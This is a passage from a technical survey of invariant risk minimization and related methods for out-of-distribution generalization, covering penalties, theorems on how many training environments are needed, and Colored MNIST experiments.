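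Their guarantees therefore assume equal noise. They prove that, in a linear model, equal risks identify the direct causes of Y if the environments include three different interventions on each input. For any other predictor, the risk is a quadratic function of the value that the intervention sets, so at most two values can give the same risk.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and IRM 66.9%, with settings that the 2019 researchers had chosen using the test environment. V-REx also did better than IRM when the training environments differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. But neither method was reliable. In a search over 340 random settings with strong imbalance, V-REx beat random guessing in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the kind of imbalance, and IRM never did. On three ordinary image datasets, V-REx's accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's.

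Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx's penalty lacked a theoretical justification. They propose a slightly different variance penalty and a rule for tuning its weight.

### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among patients it gives a 90% chance of illness, 90% should be ill. Wald and colleagues require calibration in each training environment separately. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier is calibrated on the pooled data but probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

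For a binary label, Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment satisfies the conditional-mean criterion applied to its output. Conversely, a classifier that satisfies this criterion can be calibrated in every environment just by relabelling its outputs, which never increases its squared error.

Their penalty, CLOvE, adds up a calibration error for each environment. Let r_i be the classifier's confidence on example i, and let c_i be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The error is the average over all pairs of examples of

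(c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) · k(r_i, r_j),

where the kernel k measures how similar the two confidences are. With a suitable kernel, the average is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The squared gradient in IRMv1 has the same form for squared loss, with labels and outputs in place of correctness and confidence, and with φ_i·φ_j as the kernel. That kernel allows an error at 0.9557 to offset an error at 0.2943.

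In the logistic version of the counterexample with colour as the stable feature, most CLOvE networks came close to the loss of the best invariant classifier. With the digit as the stable feature, CLOvE had difficulty because the networks misread digits at about the same rate as the 5% error they were supposed to detect. On the original Colored MNIST, both CLOvE and IRMv1 found nearly invariant networks, but IRMv1 found them in more of the random settings.

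Comparing pairs also makes the penalty computationally demanding, so Wald and colleagues could not apply it to the full dataset at once and used batches of 512 examples per environment. They had no version for regression. A constant prediction can also be perfectly calibrated, so CLOvE still needs the risk term.

Calibration may be more useful for choosing between trained networks. Across networks trained with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE on Colored MNIST, the average calibration error on held-out training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. This addresses one of IRM's main practical problems, that researchers cannot tell from training data which runs have succeeded, though the evidence comes from a single artificial dataset.

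Wald and colleagues used the CLOvE penalty to retrain the top layers of networks that were already trained. For networks first trained in the ordinary way, this raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8% on tumour images from a new hospital, and from 32.6% to 44.2% on satellite images from the worst region. Some of the gain may come from additional data, because they retrained on held-out data from several environments and their main tables include no network retrained on the same data without the penalty.

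*CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) offers another way to score a finished representation, which is to reweight one environment's inputs to resemble another's and check whether the average prediction matches. This check can miss a violation because it compares only averages. In the two-bit environments, every such average is zero by symmetry, so the score is zero divided by zero and cannot detect the counterexample.

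### Mutual-information penalties

In *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) penalise I(Y; E | Φ(X)), the information that the environment adds about the label once the features are known. They estimate it with two classifiers, one given only the features and the other also given the name of the environment. The penalty is the difference between their losses, and they train the representation so that the second classifier does no better than the first. A further term, with weight β, limits how much information the features retain about the input.

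The penalty covers the label's whole distribution, so nothing can cancel. In the counterexample, the penalty is zero for X1 and about 0.0012 bits for the pair of features, while X2 adds 0.086 bits of information about the label. Without the β term, X1 alone scores better than the pair once λ exceeds about 75.

A quantity this small is hard to estimate. With 1,000 examples per environment, chance differences alone would produce an average of about 0.0014 bits. The estimate also depends on how well both classifiers are trained, since a poor second classifier makes any representation look invariant. The penalty also rejects X1 in Example 1, because it enforces the stronger, conditional-independence form of the criterion.

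Li and colleagues tested the method on a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, where it reached 74.2% accuracy against 58.0% for IRM and 11.2% for ERM. The invariance penalty's contribution to this result is unclear. They report 69.5% without the penalty and 66.9% without the β term, but the same two figures, with the same standard deviations, also appear for a different dataset, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. The method is also sensitive to β. On rotated digits, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%.

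Over seven standard image datasets, their method averaged 64.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM, 62.0% for IRM and 60.6% for V-REx.

### The reciprocal twin

Huh and Baidya propose a principle, MRI, that keeps the mean output for a given label the same across environments, whereas IRM keeps the mean label for a given output the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the mean of Yφ be equal in all training environments.

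The counterexample fails this test because its means, 0.698 and 0.665, differ. IRMv1 misses this difference because it compares each mean only with the mean of φ² in the same environment, and those match. MRI-v1 compares the two means with each other. For a·X1 + b·X2 they differ by 0.1·b, so the predictor passes only if it drops X2. The condition is linear in the weights, which leaves a single minimum and prevents training from getting stuck at zero, as it often does with IRMv1.

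MRI is a version of matching within each label, and it requires a stronger assumption about the data. Huh and Baidya state that the distributions of both the label and the invariant features must stay constant across environments. In Example 1, the mean of X1·Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only combinations that pass are uncorrelated with Y, so the best of them predicts zero.

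Huh and Baidya tested a version of Colored MNIST close to the counterexample. The digit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time. The colour indicates the wrong label 0% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. They trained the reference network on data in which colour carried no information about the label.

| Method | Test loss | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
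| Reference network | 0.24 | 94 |
| ERM | 0.73 | 80 |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90 |

A classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69, so IRMv1 with the ordinary penalty learned almost nothing. With the better optimiser, IRMv1 matches MRI-v1 in accuracy but has a much higher loss. Huh and Baidya trace this to the same effect as in the two-bit case, where every predictor with more weight on X1 than on X2 has the same accuracy. Studies that report only accuracy can therefore miss this failure.

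On two-class tasks from photographs, MRI-v1 did not improve on ERM's accuracy, but its test loss was lower. On VLCS, it scored 71% against ERM's 75%, with a loss of 0.64 against 0.92. On the wildlife-camera images, it scored 36% against 39%, with a loss of 1.30 against 1.52.

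## How many environments are needed and how different they must be

All the penalties described so far check invariance in the training environments. But IRM is meant for environments that supplied no data, so features that are invariant in training must also be invariant in those environments. We cannot expect this with a single training environment, because every representation then satisfies Definition 3.

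Adding environments helps only if the spurious correlations change between them while the invariant relationship stays the same. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so a spurious feature looks invariant across them. An arbitrary split can also destroy a real invariance. For example, splitting the two-bit data by whether X1 agrees with the label would make X1 always right in one part and always wrong in the other, so IRM would reject it.

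### A count for linear data

Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper gives a sufficient condition for linear data. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that

Y^e = γ·Z1^e + ε^e and X^e = S(Z1^e, Z2^e).

Z1 contains hidden stable variables, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of them. Z2 contains everything else, such as effects of Y, and may be correlated with Z1 and with the noise in any way. The fixed matrix S mixes Z1 and Z2 into d observed inputs, and some linear map must be able to recover Z1 from those inputs. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent linear features.

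The theorem requires the training environments to be in *linear general position* of degree r. For a given predictor, let q_e be the vector of mean products of each input with the prediction error in environment e. The environments are in general position if, for every predictor with the wrong coefficients, the vectors q_e together span more than d − r dimensions.

If a predictor satisfies the normal equations in every environment, none of its features can linearly predict its error, so Φ maps every q_e to zero. Because Φ has rank r, it can map only a subspace of d − r dimensions to zero, but the q_e of a wrong predictor span more than d − r dimensions. The predictor must therefore be γ·Z1, which is invariant across all environments.

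The number of environments comes from counting equations. A wrong predictor has d coefficients to adjust. Squeezing the vectors q_e from m environments into d − r dimensions imposes r(m − d + r) conditions on them. Once the conditions outnumber the coefficients, typical data allow no solution, which happens when

m > d − r + d/r.

For d = 10, the right-hand side is 7 at rank 5 and 19 at rank 1. The theorem requires at least this many environments, but the definition of general position requires strictly more, so the safe numbers are 8 and 20. A linear predictor of rank 1 on the 392 numbers in a Colored MNIST image would need more than 783 environments, but the experiment had two.

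The condition is often stricter than necessary. Example 1 has d = 2 and r = 1, which gives a count of 3, but two noise levels excluded every predictor except the right one and the zero predictor. No number of noise levels puts Example 1 in general position. The feature 2·X1 − X2 is uncorrelated with Y at every noise level, so it always passes, with a prediction of zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such failures have measure zero, so they almost never occur if the environments' covariance matrices vary freely. But real environments may well differ in only one respect, such as the noise level.

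Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. They suspect that two environments are enough when only the causal features can give the same conditional mean in both, but they leave open which problems meet this condition. They also tried to extend the theorem to non-linear representations, using the idea that each new environment removes one degree of freedom, but could not formulate a suitable version of general position.

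### Gaussian features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that Theorem 9 does not tell us the rank of the representation that IRM will choose, or what happens when there are too few environments. They answer the second question exactly for a simple model of classification:

- The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- There are d_c invariant features, z_c, which are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c².
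- There are d_e environmental features, z_e, which are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e².
- The input is x = f(z_c, z_e), where f never maps two different sets of features to the same input.

Only μ_e and σ_e² change between environments, so the environmental features are spurious. The best predictor that does not use them has log-odds 2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² + log(η/(1 − η)), and Rosenfeld and colleagues call it the optimal invariant predictor. They assume unlimited data from each of E training environments.

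If the classifier f and the representation Φ are linear, the optimum of IRM is the invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments E exceeds the number of environmental features d_e, apart from degenerate cases. With three invariant and six environmental features, this requires at least seven environments, whereas the formula in Theorem 9 gives nine at rank 3.

A small example shows how IRM fails below the threshold. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and there is one invariant feature with mean y and two environmental features, all with variance 1. The environmental features have means (2y, y) in one training environment and (y, 2y) in the other, so each feature's relation to the label changes. But their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so the log-odds of the label given the sum are always three times the sum. The sum therefore satisfies the conditional-independence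 criterion in training. The last column of the table gives the accuracy in a new environment where the environmental features have reversed, with means (−2y, −y).

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments (%) | Accuracy after the reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Sum of the environmental features | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| Both | 99.0 | 6.8 |

All three predictors meet the constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest risk. A better penalty would not help, because the selected predictor satisfies the criterion itself in the training environments. A third training environment would rule out the sum, unless its mean lay on the straight line through (2, 1) and (1, 2).

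The general construction looks for a direction p in the space of environmental features such that

p·μ_e = σ_e² μ̃ for every training environment e,

with the same number μ̃ each time. The feature p·z_e then has mean y·σ_e²·μ̃ and variance σ_e². Its log-odds are twice the mean over the variance, times its value, which is 2μ̃ times the value in every environment. Each environment contributes one equation, and p has d_e entries, so a solution exists whenever E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent.

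Rosenfeld and colleagues show that μ̃, which measures how informative the combined feature is, can be large. If it were tiny, IRM's solution would be close to the invariant predictor and the failure would hardly matter. In any environment where σ_e·μ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c and the labels are not too unbalanced, a predictor that uses only the environmental features meets the constraint and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. In their simulations with unit variances, σ_e·μ̃ was close to √(d_e − E). If the invariant features have a typical strength of √d_c, the environmental predictor makes fewer errors until the number of environments, E, reaches about d_e − d_c. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, this threshold is about 90 environments.

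They also trained IRM on data from the model. The data had three invariant features, which allowed 71.9% accuracy, and six environmental features, which allowed 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed badly when the environmental features reversed. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, but even then training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

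This seems to contradict the experiments in which two or three environments were enough. Part of the explanation is that Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, the colour, so two environments already exceed d_e. Fewer environments can also be enough when their means are linearly dependent. If all the spurious features become stronger and weaker together, every mean is a multiple of the same vector. Two environments with equal variances but different means are then enough for any d_e, because p·μ_e can be the same in both only if it is zero. That may be why three environments were enough for ten effects of Y in the 2019 simulations, where the environments differed in a single number. The number of environments needed therefore depends on how many independent ways the spurious features change, which is hard to know for photographs.

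### Non-linear representations

With a flexible non-linear representation, even having E > d_e environments does not guarantee that IRM finds the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 6.1 by constructing a predictor that behaves differently near the training data and away from them. If every σ_e is 1, the construction places a ball of radius √(ε·d_e), with ε > 1, around each training mean μ_e and around −μ_e, the mean for the other label. In high dimensions, almost every Gaussian vector lies about √d_e from its mean, so nearly all the training examples fall inside the balls.

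Inside the balls, Φ outputs only the invariant features. Outside, it outputs the environmental features too, and the classifier gives them the weights that ERM would. This predictor is therefore identical to the optimal invariant predictor except on a fraction of the training distribution no larger than

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For d_e = 100 and ε = 2, p is 0.0000037, or about one example in 270,000, so a training set of 60,000 images would usually contain no example on which the two predictors differ. The squared-gradient penalty is on the order of p² times a factor that depends on d_e and the size of the means, so it shrinks exponentially as d_e grows.

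Now consider a new environment whose mean lies at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e from every training mean and every mirror image. Nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction

q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ)

of them. With two training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0001. If the new mean is also a sufficiently strong reversal of the training means, and ERM's weights suit each training environment reasonably well, the predictor's error rate is above 0.975 − q. In this case it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

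This failure occurs only where the environmental features are both reversed and unlike anything in training. If the new environment exactly reverses one of the training means, its examples fall inside the balls, because the balls also surround the mirror images of those means. The predictor then ignores the environmental features and works as intended.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem proves that a bad predictor with a very small penalty exists, but not that training finds it. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that, in this setting, IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM. For a fixed λ, the bad predictor will often have a lower objective than the invariant one, because its risk is lower by an amount of order p while its penalty is only of order p². But to find it, a network would have to learn to switch its behaviour at the edge of the data, where switching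 improves the fit to almost no training examples. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

The same argument applies to any method that evaluates predictors only on the training distribution. For V-REx, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the constructed predictor's error rate can vary between environments only through the fraction p, so the variance of the error rates is at most p²/4. V-REx also fails on their linear construction when σ_e² is the same in every environment, because the combined feature then has the same distribution given the label in each environment, so the risks are equal.

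### Families in which two environments suffice

More positive results depend on limiting how environments can vary. Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments indexed by a parameter θ, such as the colour's error rate in the two-bit environments. They ask when a predictor that is invariant for some values of θ must be invariant for all values.

It is not enough for the environments to change continuously with θ. In their Proposition 7, θ runs from 0 to 1, and the training environments cover every value up to 1/4. Over this range, X1 is wrong 10% of the time, while the error rate of X2 rises from 0 to 30%. Beyond 1/4, X2 stays at 30% and the error rate of X1 rises towards 100%. The predictor 0.8·X1 is therefore invariant across infinitely many training environments, and nothing in their data indicates that it will fail at larger values of θ.

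Proposition 8 rules out such changes by requiring every probability to be an analytic function of θ. An analytic function equals a convergent power series near each point, as polynomials and exponentials do, so its values on a short interval determine its values everywhere. If the inputs and labels also have finitely many possible values, then for almost any two environments, a representation that satisfies the full criterion in both also satisfies it in the whole family.

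The proof groups input values that a representation maps to the same output. For each group, the mean label is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ. If this ratio is not constant, two randomly chosen values of θ almost surely give different means, so two environments are enough to detect the violation of invariance. Because there are finitely many groups, almost every pair of environments reveals all the violations at once.

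This argument does not carry over to IRMv1. A predictor's outputs can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidates, and some may happen to have a zero gradient in both training environments. Kamath and colleagues prove their result for IRMv1 only when the training values of θ have non-zero measure, which requires infinitely many environments. Two training environments are enough in the two-bit case, although the predictors that pass still include the wrong ones from the counterexample.

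For continuous inputs, the proof requires infinitely many environments even for the full criterion, and Kamath and colleagues do not know whether a finite number could be enough. The Gaussian model shows that two environments are not enough in general, because when there are two or more environmental features, one can construct a misleading combination of them for almost any pair of environments.

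Digital images have finitely many possible values, so Proposition 8 covers them in principle. But a black-and-white image of 14 by 14 pixels has 2^196 possible values, and the number of groups is far larger, so some groups will have almost the same mean label in both environments. The proposition excludes exact coincidences, which is what matters with unlimited data, but near coincidences are indistinguishable from exact ones in a finite sample.

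### The number of examples

Whether IRM needs more data than ordinary training depends on why the environments differ, according to *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares the two for a version of IRM that minimises the risk among predictors whose average squared gradient is at most ε.

Under *covariate shift*, only the distribution of the inputs changes, and the mean label given the whole input is the same everywhere. ERM then already aims at the right predictor. Suppose there are H candidate predictors, the right one is among them, and each loss is at most L. To come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ, ERM needs

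(8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ)

examples. IRM needs the larger of

(8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ),

where L′ bounds the gradient from a single example. With a million candidates, L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the totals are about 14,000 for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better under covariate shift. With a stricter limit on the gradient, however, IRM's guarantee becomes much more expensive. At ε = 0.01 it needs about 590,000 examples.

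The comparison changes when the input contains effects of the label, or when a hidden variable influences both the label and part of the input. ERM then converges to the wrong predictor even with unlimited data. For the linear model of Theorem 9, with some additional conditions, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within √ε of the right coefficients, given

(16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2H/δ)

examples. They had to correct an error in the original proof, which Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai had found, but the main conclusions did not change.

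The bound is too loose for planning an experiment. In the two-bit environments, the colour predictor 0.7·X2 has a squared gradient of 0.0049, so ε would have to be slightly below that to exclude it. At ε = 0.005 and the other numbers as above, the formula gives about 11 million examples. Yet a thousand examples per environment are enough to see that the colour's reliability differs between environments. The two-bit environments do not fit the linear model exactly, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

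The guarantee also needs many environments. It assumes a form of general position at least as strong as the rank-1 version, the most demanding case in Theorem 9. If Y is a polynomial of degree p in the stable variables, the number of environments must grow like d^p, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, a quadratic needs on the order of 100 environments and a cubic on the order of 1,000. The assumptions also require every candidate predictor to have coefficients above a minimum size, which excludes the zero predictor.

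Ahuja and colleagues tested the predicted pattern on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In one version, they selected images so that colour and digit became correlated, which produces covariate shift, and IRM and ERM performed similarly. In the original version, where the colour depends on the label, IRM was clearly better at every data size. It was also better when a hidden variable linked the colour to the label errors, but its test error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for random guessing. They suggest that IRM may need more data when there are hidden common causes. IRM also did better than ERM in the fourth version, which combined the last two mechanisms.

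Collecting data by environment in order to use IRM has little benefit if the labels depend on the whole input in the same way in every environment and every environment covers the same range of inputs.

### Data without environment labels

Many datasets do not record where each example came from. In 2021 Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel proposed a way to construct environments from pooled data, called environment inference for invariant learning, or EIIL. It has three steps:

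1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM, or another invariance method, on these environments.

The two-bit environments show why this can work. When the usual pair is pooled, X1 is wrong 25% of the time and X2, the colour, is wrong 15% of the time. If the reference model is φ = 0.7·X2 and the loss is squared error, each example contributes (φ − Y)φ to the gradient, which is −0.21 if the colour agrees with the label and +1.19 if it does not. The penalty is largest when all the negative contributions are in one environment and all the positive ones are in the other. EIIL therefore puts every example whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other.

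The colour's error rate is then 0% in one inferred environment and 100% in the other, compared with 10% and 20% in the real ones. X1 is still wrong 25% of the time in both inferred environments, because its errors are independent of the colour's. IRM can now reject the colour easily. The ERM solution, which combines both features, leads to the same division.

Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, use a similar idea with a single training environment and no invariance penalty. They train one network in the ordinary way, then select a subset of the data in which, for each label the network predicts, half of the examples have true label 0 and half have true label 1. In this subset the first network's predictions carry no information about the true label, so a second network trained on it must use another feature. In the pooled two-bit data, the method would keep all the examples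 with a misleading colour and an equal number of the others, together about 30% of the total. X1 would still predict the label correctly in 75% of the kept examples.

Both methods work only if ordinary training learns the spurious feature. Li and Xie state this as an assumption, and their theory also requires no hidden variables and the same label-error rate in every environment. The methods do harm when the stable feature is stronger than the spurious one. In environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), ERM relies mainly on X1. EIIL would then divide the examples by whether X1 is correct, and IRM would discard X1 and keep the colour. Matching on the first network's predictions would likewise remove the information in X1 and leave the second network with the colour.

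No improvement in the algorithm can remove the need for some such assumption. Yong Lin, Shengyu Zhu, Lu Tan and Peng Cui proved this in a 2022 paper on a method called ZIN. Their argument is that the same pooled data can come from two different sets of environments with different invariant features. The two-bit model gives a simple case, with equal amounts of data from each environment:

| | Error rates of X1 | Error rates of X2 | Pooled error rates | Invariant feature |
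|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 25% and 25% | 10% and 20% | 25% and 15% | X1 |
| Case B | 20% and 30% | 15% and 15% | 25% and 15% | X2 |

In both cases the errors of X1 and X2 are independent in the pooled data, because one of the two error rates is the same in every environment. The two cases therefore have the same pooled distribution of X1, X2 and Y. Any method that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one, even with more data or a larger network. EIIL selects X1 in both.

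ZIN avoids this problem by using additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. It learns a function that assigns examples to environments using only this information. The function is trained to find the assignment that most exposes the current model's lack of invariance, while the model is trained to be invariant across the resulting environments. Only the colour's reliability would vary with place in case A, and only the shape's would in case B.

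The additional information must meet two conditions. Every division of the data based on it must leave the relation between the invariant features and the label unchanged, and for every spurious feature, at least one division must show a change in that feature's relation to the label. The label generally fails the first condition, because dividing the data by label changes the label's distribution for any given value of the features. A record of place or time may meet both conditions, but this depends on how the data arose and cannot be determined from the pooled data. Li and Xie's assumption cannot be checked from the pooled data either, and their proposed test of it also requires some extra information about the environment.

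## When the criterion holds for the wrong features or for none

Suppose that IRM has unlimited data and finds the most accurate predictor that satisfies the criterion in every training environment. Whether this predictor does well in new environments still depends on how the environments differ.

### Conditions under which IRM is optimal

Shoji Toyota and Kenji Fukumizu give a fairly general positive answer in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They split the input into two parts, X1 and X2, and let 𝓔_all contain every distribution in which Y depends on X1 in one fixed way. X1 may have any distribution, and X2 may be related to X1 and Y in any way. They prove that every solution of the constrained problem then minimises the out-of-distribution risk, under these conditions:

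- Every continuous representation that satisfies the conditional-independence criterion in the training environments also satisfies it in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of X1.
- The representation has more dimensions than X1 (the proof needs only as many).
- Y still varies once X1 is known. For regression, Y must have a continuous density given X1. For classification, at least two labels must be possible at every value of X1.

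The proof first shows that no predictor has a lower out-of-distribution risk than the best predictor from X1 alone. For any predictor and any environment, there is a second environment with the same X1 and Y in which X2 is pure noise. The predictor cannot have a lower risk there than the best predictor from X1, which has the same risk in both environments.

It then shows that a representation must ignore X2 to satisfy the criterion everywhere. Suppose that changing X2 from red to green, with X1 held fixed, changes the features. 𝓔_all contains two environments in which X1 always has that fixed value. X2 is red exactly when the label is positive in the first, and exactly when the label is negative in the second. The features of the red input therefore occur only with positive labels in the first environment and only with negative labels in the second, which violates the criterion. So IRM can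 choose only among predictors based on X1 alone, and the training data determine the best of these because they cover all values of X1.

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem depends mainly on its first condition, which assumes that the training environments expose every violation of invariance. They consider it an open question when this holds outside simple linear models. The theorem also applies only to the constrained problem, not to IRMv1.

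### When the invariant features settle the label

The second step of the proof fails if X1 determines the label, because holding X1 fixed then also fixes the label, so X2 cannot vary with it. This happens in ordinary problems, such as recognising cows in photographs, where the shape of the animal normally determines the label.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call invariant features *fully informative* if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known, and *partly informative* otherwise. Predictions from fully informative features can still be wrong, because labels may contain random errors unrelated to the input. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is only partly informative, because the colour depends on the label after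 random errors have been introduced. Ahuja and colleagues expect invariant features to be fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, except where an object is so blurred that annotators must guess from the background.

If the invariant features are fully informative, the environments differ only by covariate shift. A representation that keeps everything, including the background, then satisfies the criterion no matter how many environments there are, so the criterion gives no grounds for preferring a different predictor from ERM's. In the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student remarks that ERM has a great chance of success when the annotation process is nearly deterministic and the same everywhere.

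Whether the extra features do any harm depends on the values they take in new environments. In a small example from Ahuja and colleagues, X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the label equals X1, and X2 agrees with X1 more than half of the time, at a rate that varies between environments. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

w1·X1 + w2·X2 ≥ (w1 + w2)/2.

The classifier makes no errors in training whenever w1 is larger than the absolute value of w2. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5, it classifies all four combinations of 0 and 1 correctly. But if X1 is 0 and X2 is 3 in a new environment, the weighted sum is 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1. Only w2 = 0 prevents such errors for every value of X2.

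*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) proves that reversing the spurious correlation is not enough to cause errors when features have two possible values, data is unlimited and the invariant feature is perfect. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights gives the spurious feature a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the invariant feature gets, so the classifier makes no errors however the spurious correlation changes. A network that has seen only a few cows on beaches may not have learned the shape of a cow well enough to behave this way.

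Ahuja and colleagues state the general conditions in terms of *support overlap*, which means that every feature value in a new environment also occurs in at least one training environment, though its frequency may differ. The table summarises their results for linear models, assuming enough suitable training environments. Its last two columns are for versions of ERM and IRM with an information bottleneck, an added preference for representations that carry little information.

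| Task | Invariant features | Invariant features overlap | Spurious features overlap | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck ERM | Bottleneck IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Either kind | No | Yes or no | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Classification | Partly informative | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
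| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Classification | Partly informative | Yes | Yes | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Regression | Fully informative | No | No | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Regression | Partly informative | No | No | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

In the first row, no algorithm can guarantee success. If there is a gap between the two classes in training, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and a new environment may contain examples that those boundaries classify differently. Linear regression does not have this problem, because a line fitted over one range of values also fixes the predictions outside it. In the fourth row, the combinations of invariant and spurious values must overlap, not just each kind of feature separately.

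### Choosing with an information bottleneck

The bottleneck selects the lowest-entropy representation among those that are equally accurate. Suppose X2 agrees with X1 90% of the time in the example above. Each feature alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair has 1.47 bits. X1 and the pair both allow perfect accuracy, but X2 alone does not, so the bottleneck selects X1. The general proof for fully informative features assumes that, in training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Keeping the spurious features adds that noise to the output and raises its entropy.

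Low entropy alone can also favour the wrong feature. Ahuja and colleagues describe a label that depends on whether two fair bits differ, with some random errors, and a spurious feature that copies the final label with fewer errors. The pair of fair bits has an entropy of 2 bits, while the spurious feature has at most 1 bit and predicts the label more accurately. The invariance constraint has to exclude the spurious feature, whose error rate varies between environments. IB-IRM therefore combines this constraint with the preference for low entropy.

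Entropy is hard to optimise directly, so Ahuja and colleagues instead add a penalty on the variance of the predictor's output to the IRMv1 objective, with weight γ. Variance limits entropy because a Gaussian variable has the highest entropy for a given variance.

A short calculation shows why this can remove X2 completely. Recode both features and the label as −1 and +1, and let the predictor be a·X1 + b·X2. The output times the label is then a + b when the features agree and a − b when they disagree. If they agree in a share p of the examples, the objective for ERM with the variance penalty is

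p·g(a + b) + (1 − p)·g(a − b), with g(t) = ℓ(t) + γt²,

where ℓ is the logistic or exponential loss. The same value of t minimises both terms, so a + b = a − b and b is zero. A penalty on the squared weights, as in Li's model, instead counts both cases equally whatever their shares. The more common case then gets the larger output, which leaves b positive.

Gradient descent without a penalty also brings the ratio b/a to zero in this example, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09 when the penalised version's ratio has fallen to 0.001.

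They tested the methods on the linear problems of Aubin and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of classification errors at test time.

| Invariant features | Training environments | ERM | Bottleneck ERM | IRM | Bottleneck IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37 | 2 | 46 | 43 |
| Partly informative | 3 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Partly informative | 6 | 33 | 26 | 14 | 19 |

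Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combined method when the kind of features in the data is unknown, because it succeeds in every case in the theoretical table where success is possible. In the experiment with six environments, however, the combined method failed on the fully informative problem, while the bottleneck without IRM nearly solved it. The combined method also has two penalty weights to choose, and choosing just one of them, λ, is difficult.

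Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, penalise the entropy of the features given the label, H(Φ(X) | Y), so that the penalty does not discourage information about the label itself. They assume that training produces a mixture a·Z_inv + b·Z_sp of a true invariant feature and one that only looks invariant in the training environments. Given the label, the two must be independent and both they and the mixture must have variance 1, so a² + b² = 1. A known inequality then gives

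H(a·Z_inv + b·Z_sp | Y) ≥ a²·H(Z_inv | Y) + b²·H(Z_sp | Y).

If the invariant feature has the lower entropy given the label, the mixture's entropy is lowest at b = 0.

That last assumption may not hold, because green pasture may well vary less from picture to picture than the cows standing on it, and the penalty would then favour the pasture. The penalty also cannot separate Gaussian features. Since all the variances are equal, every mixture of them has the same entropy given the label, whatever a and b are.

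### Two invariant predictors

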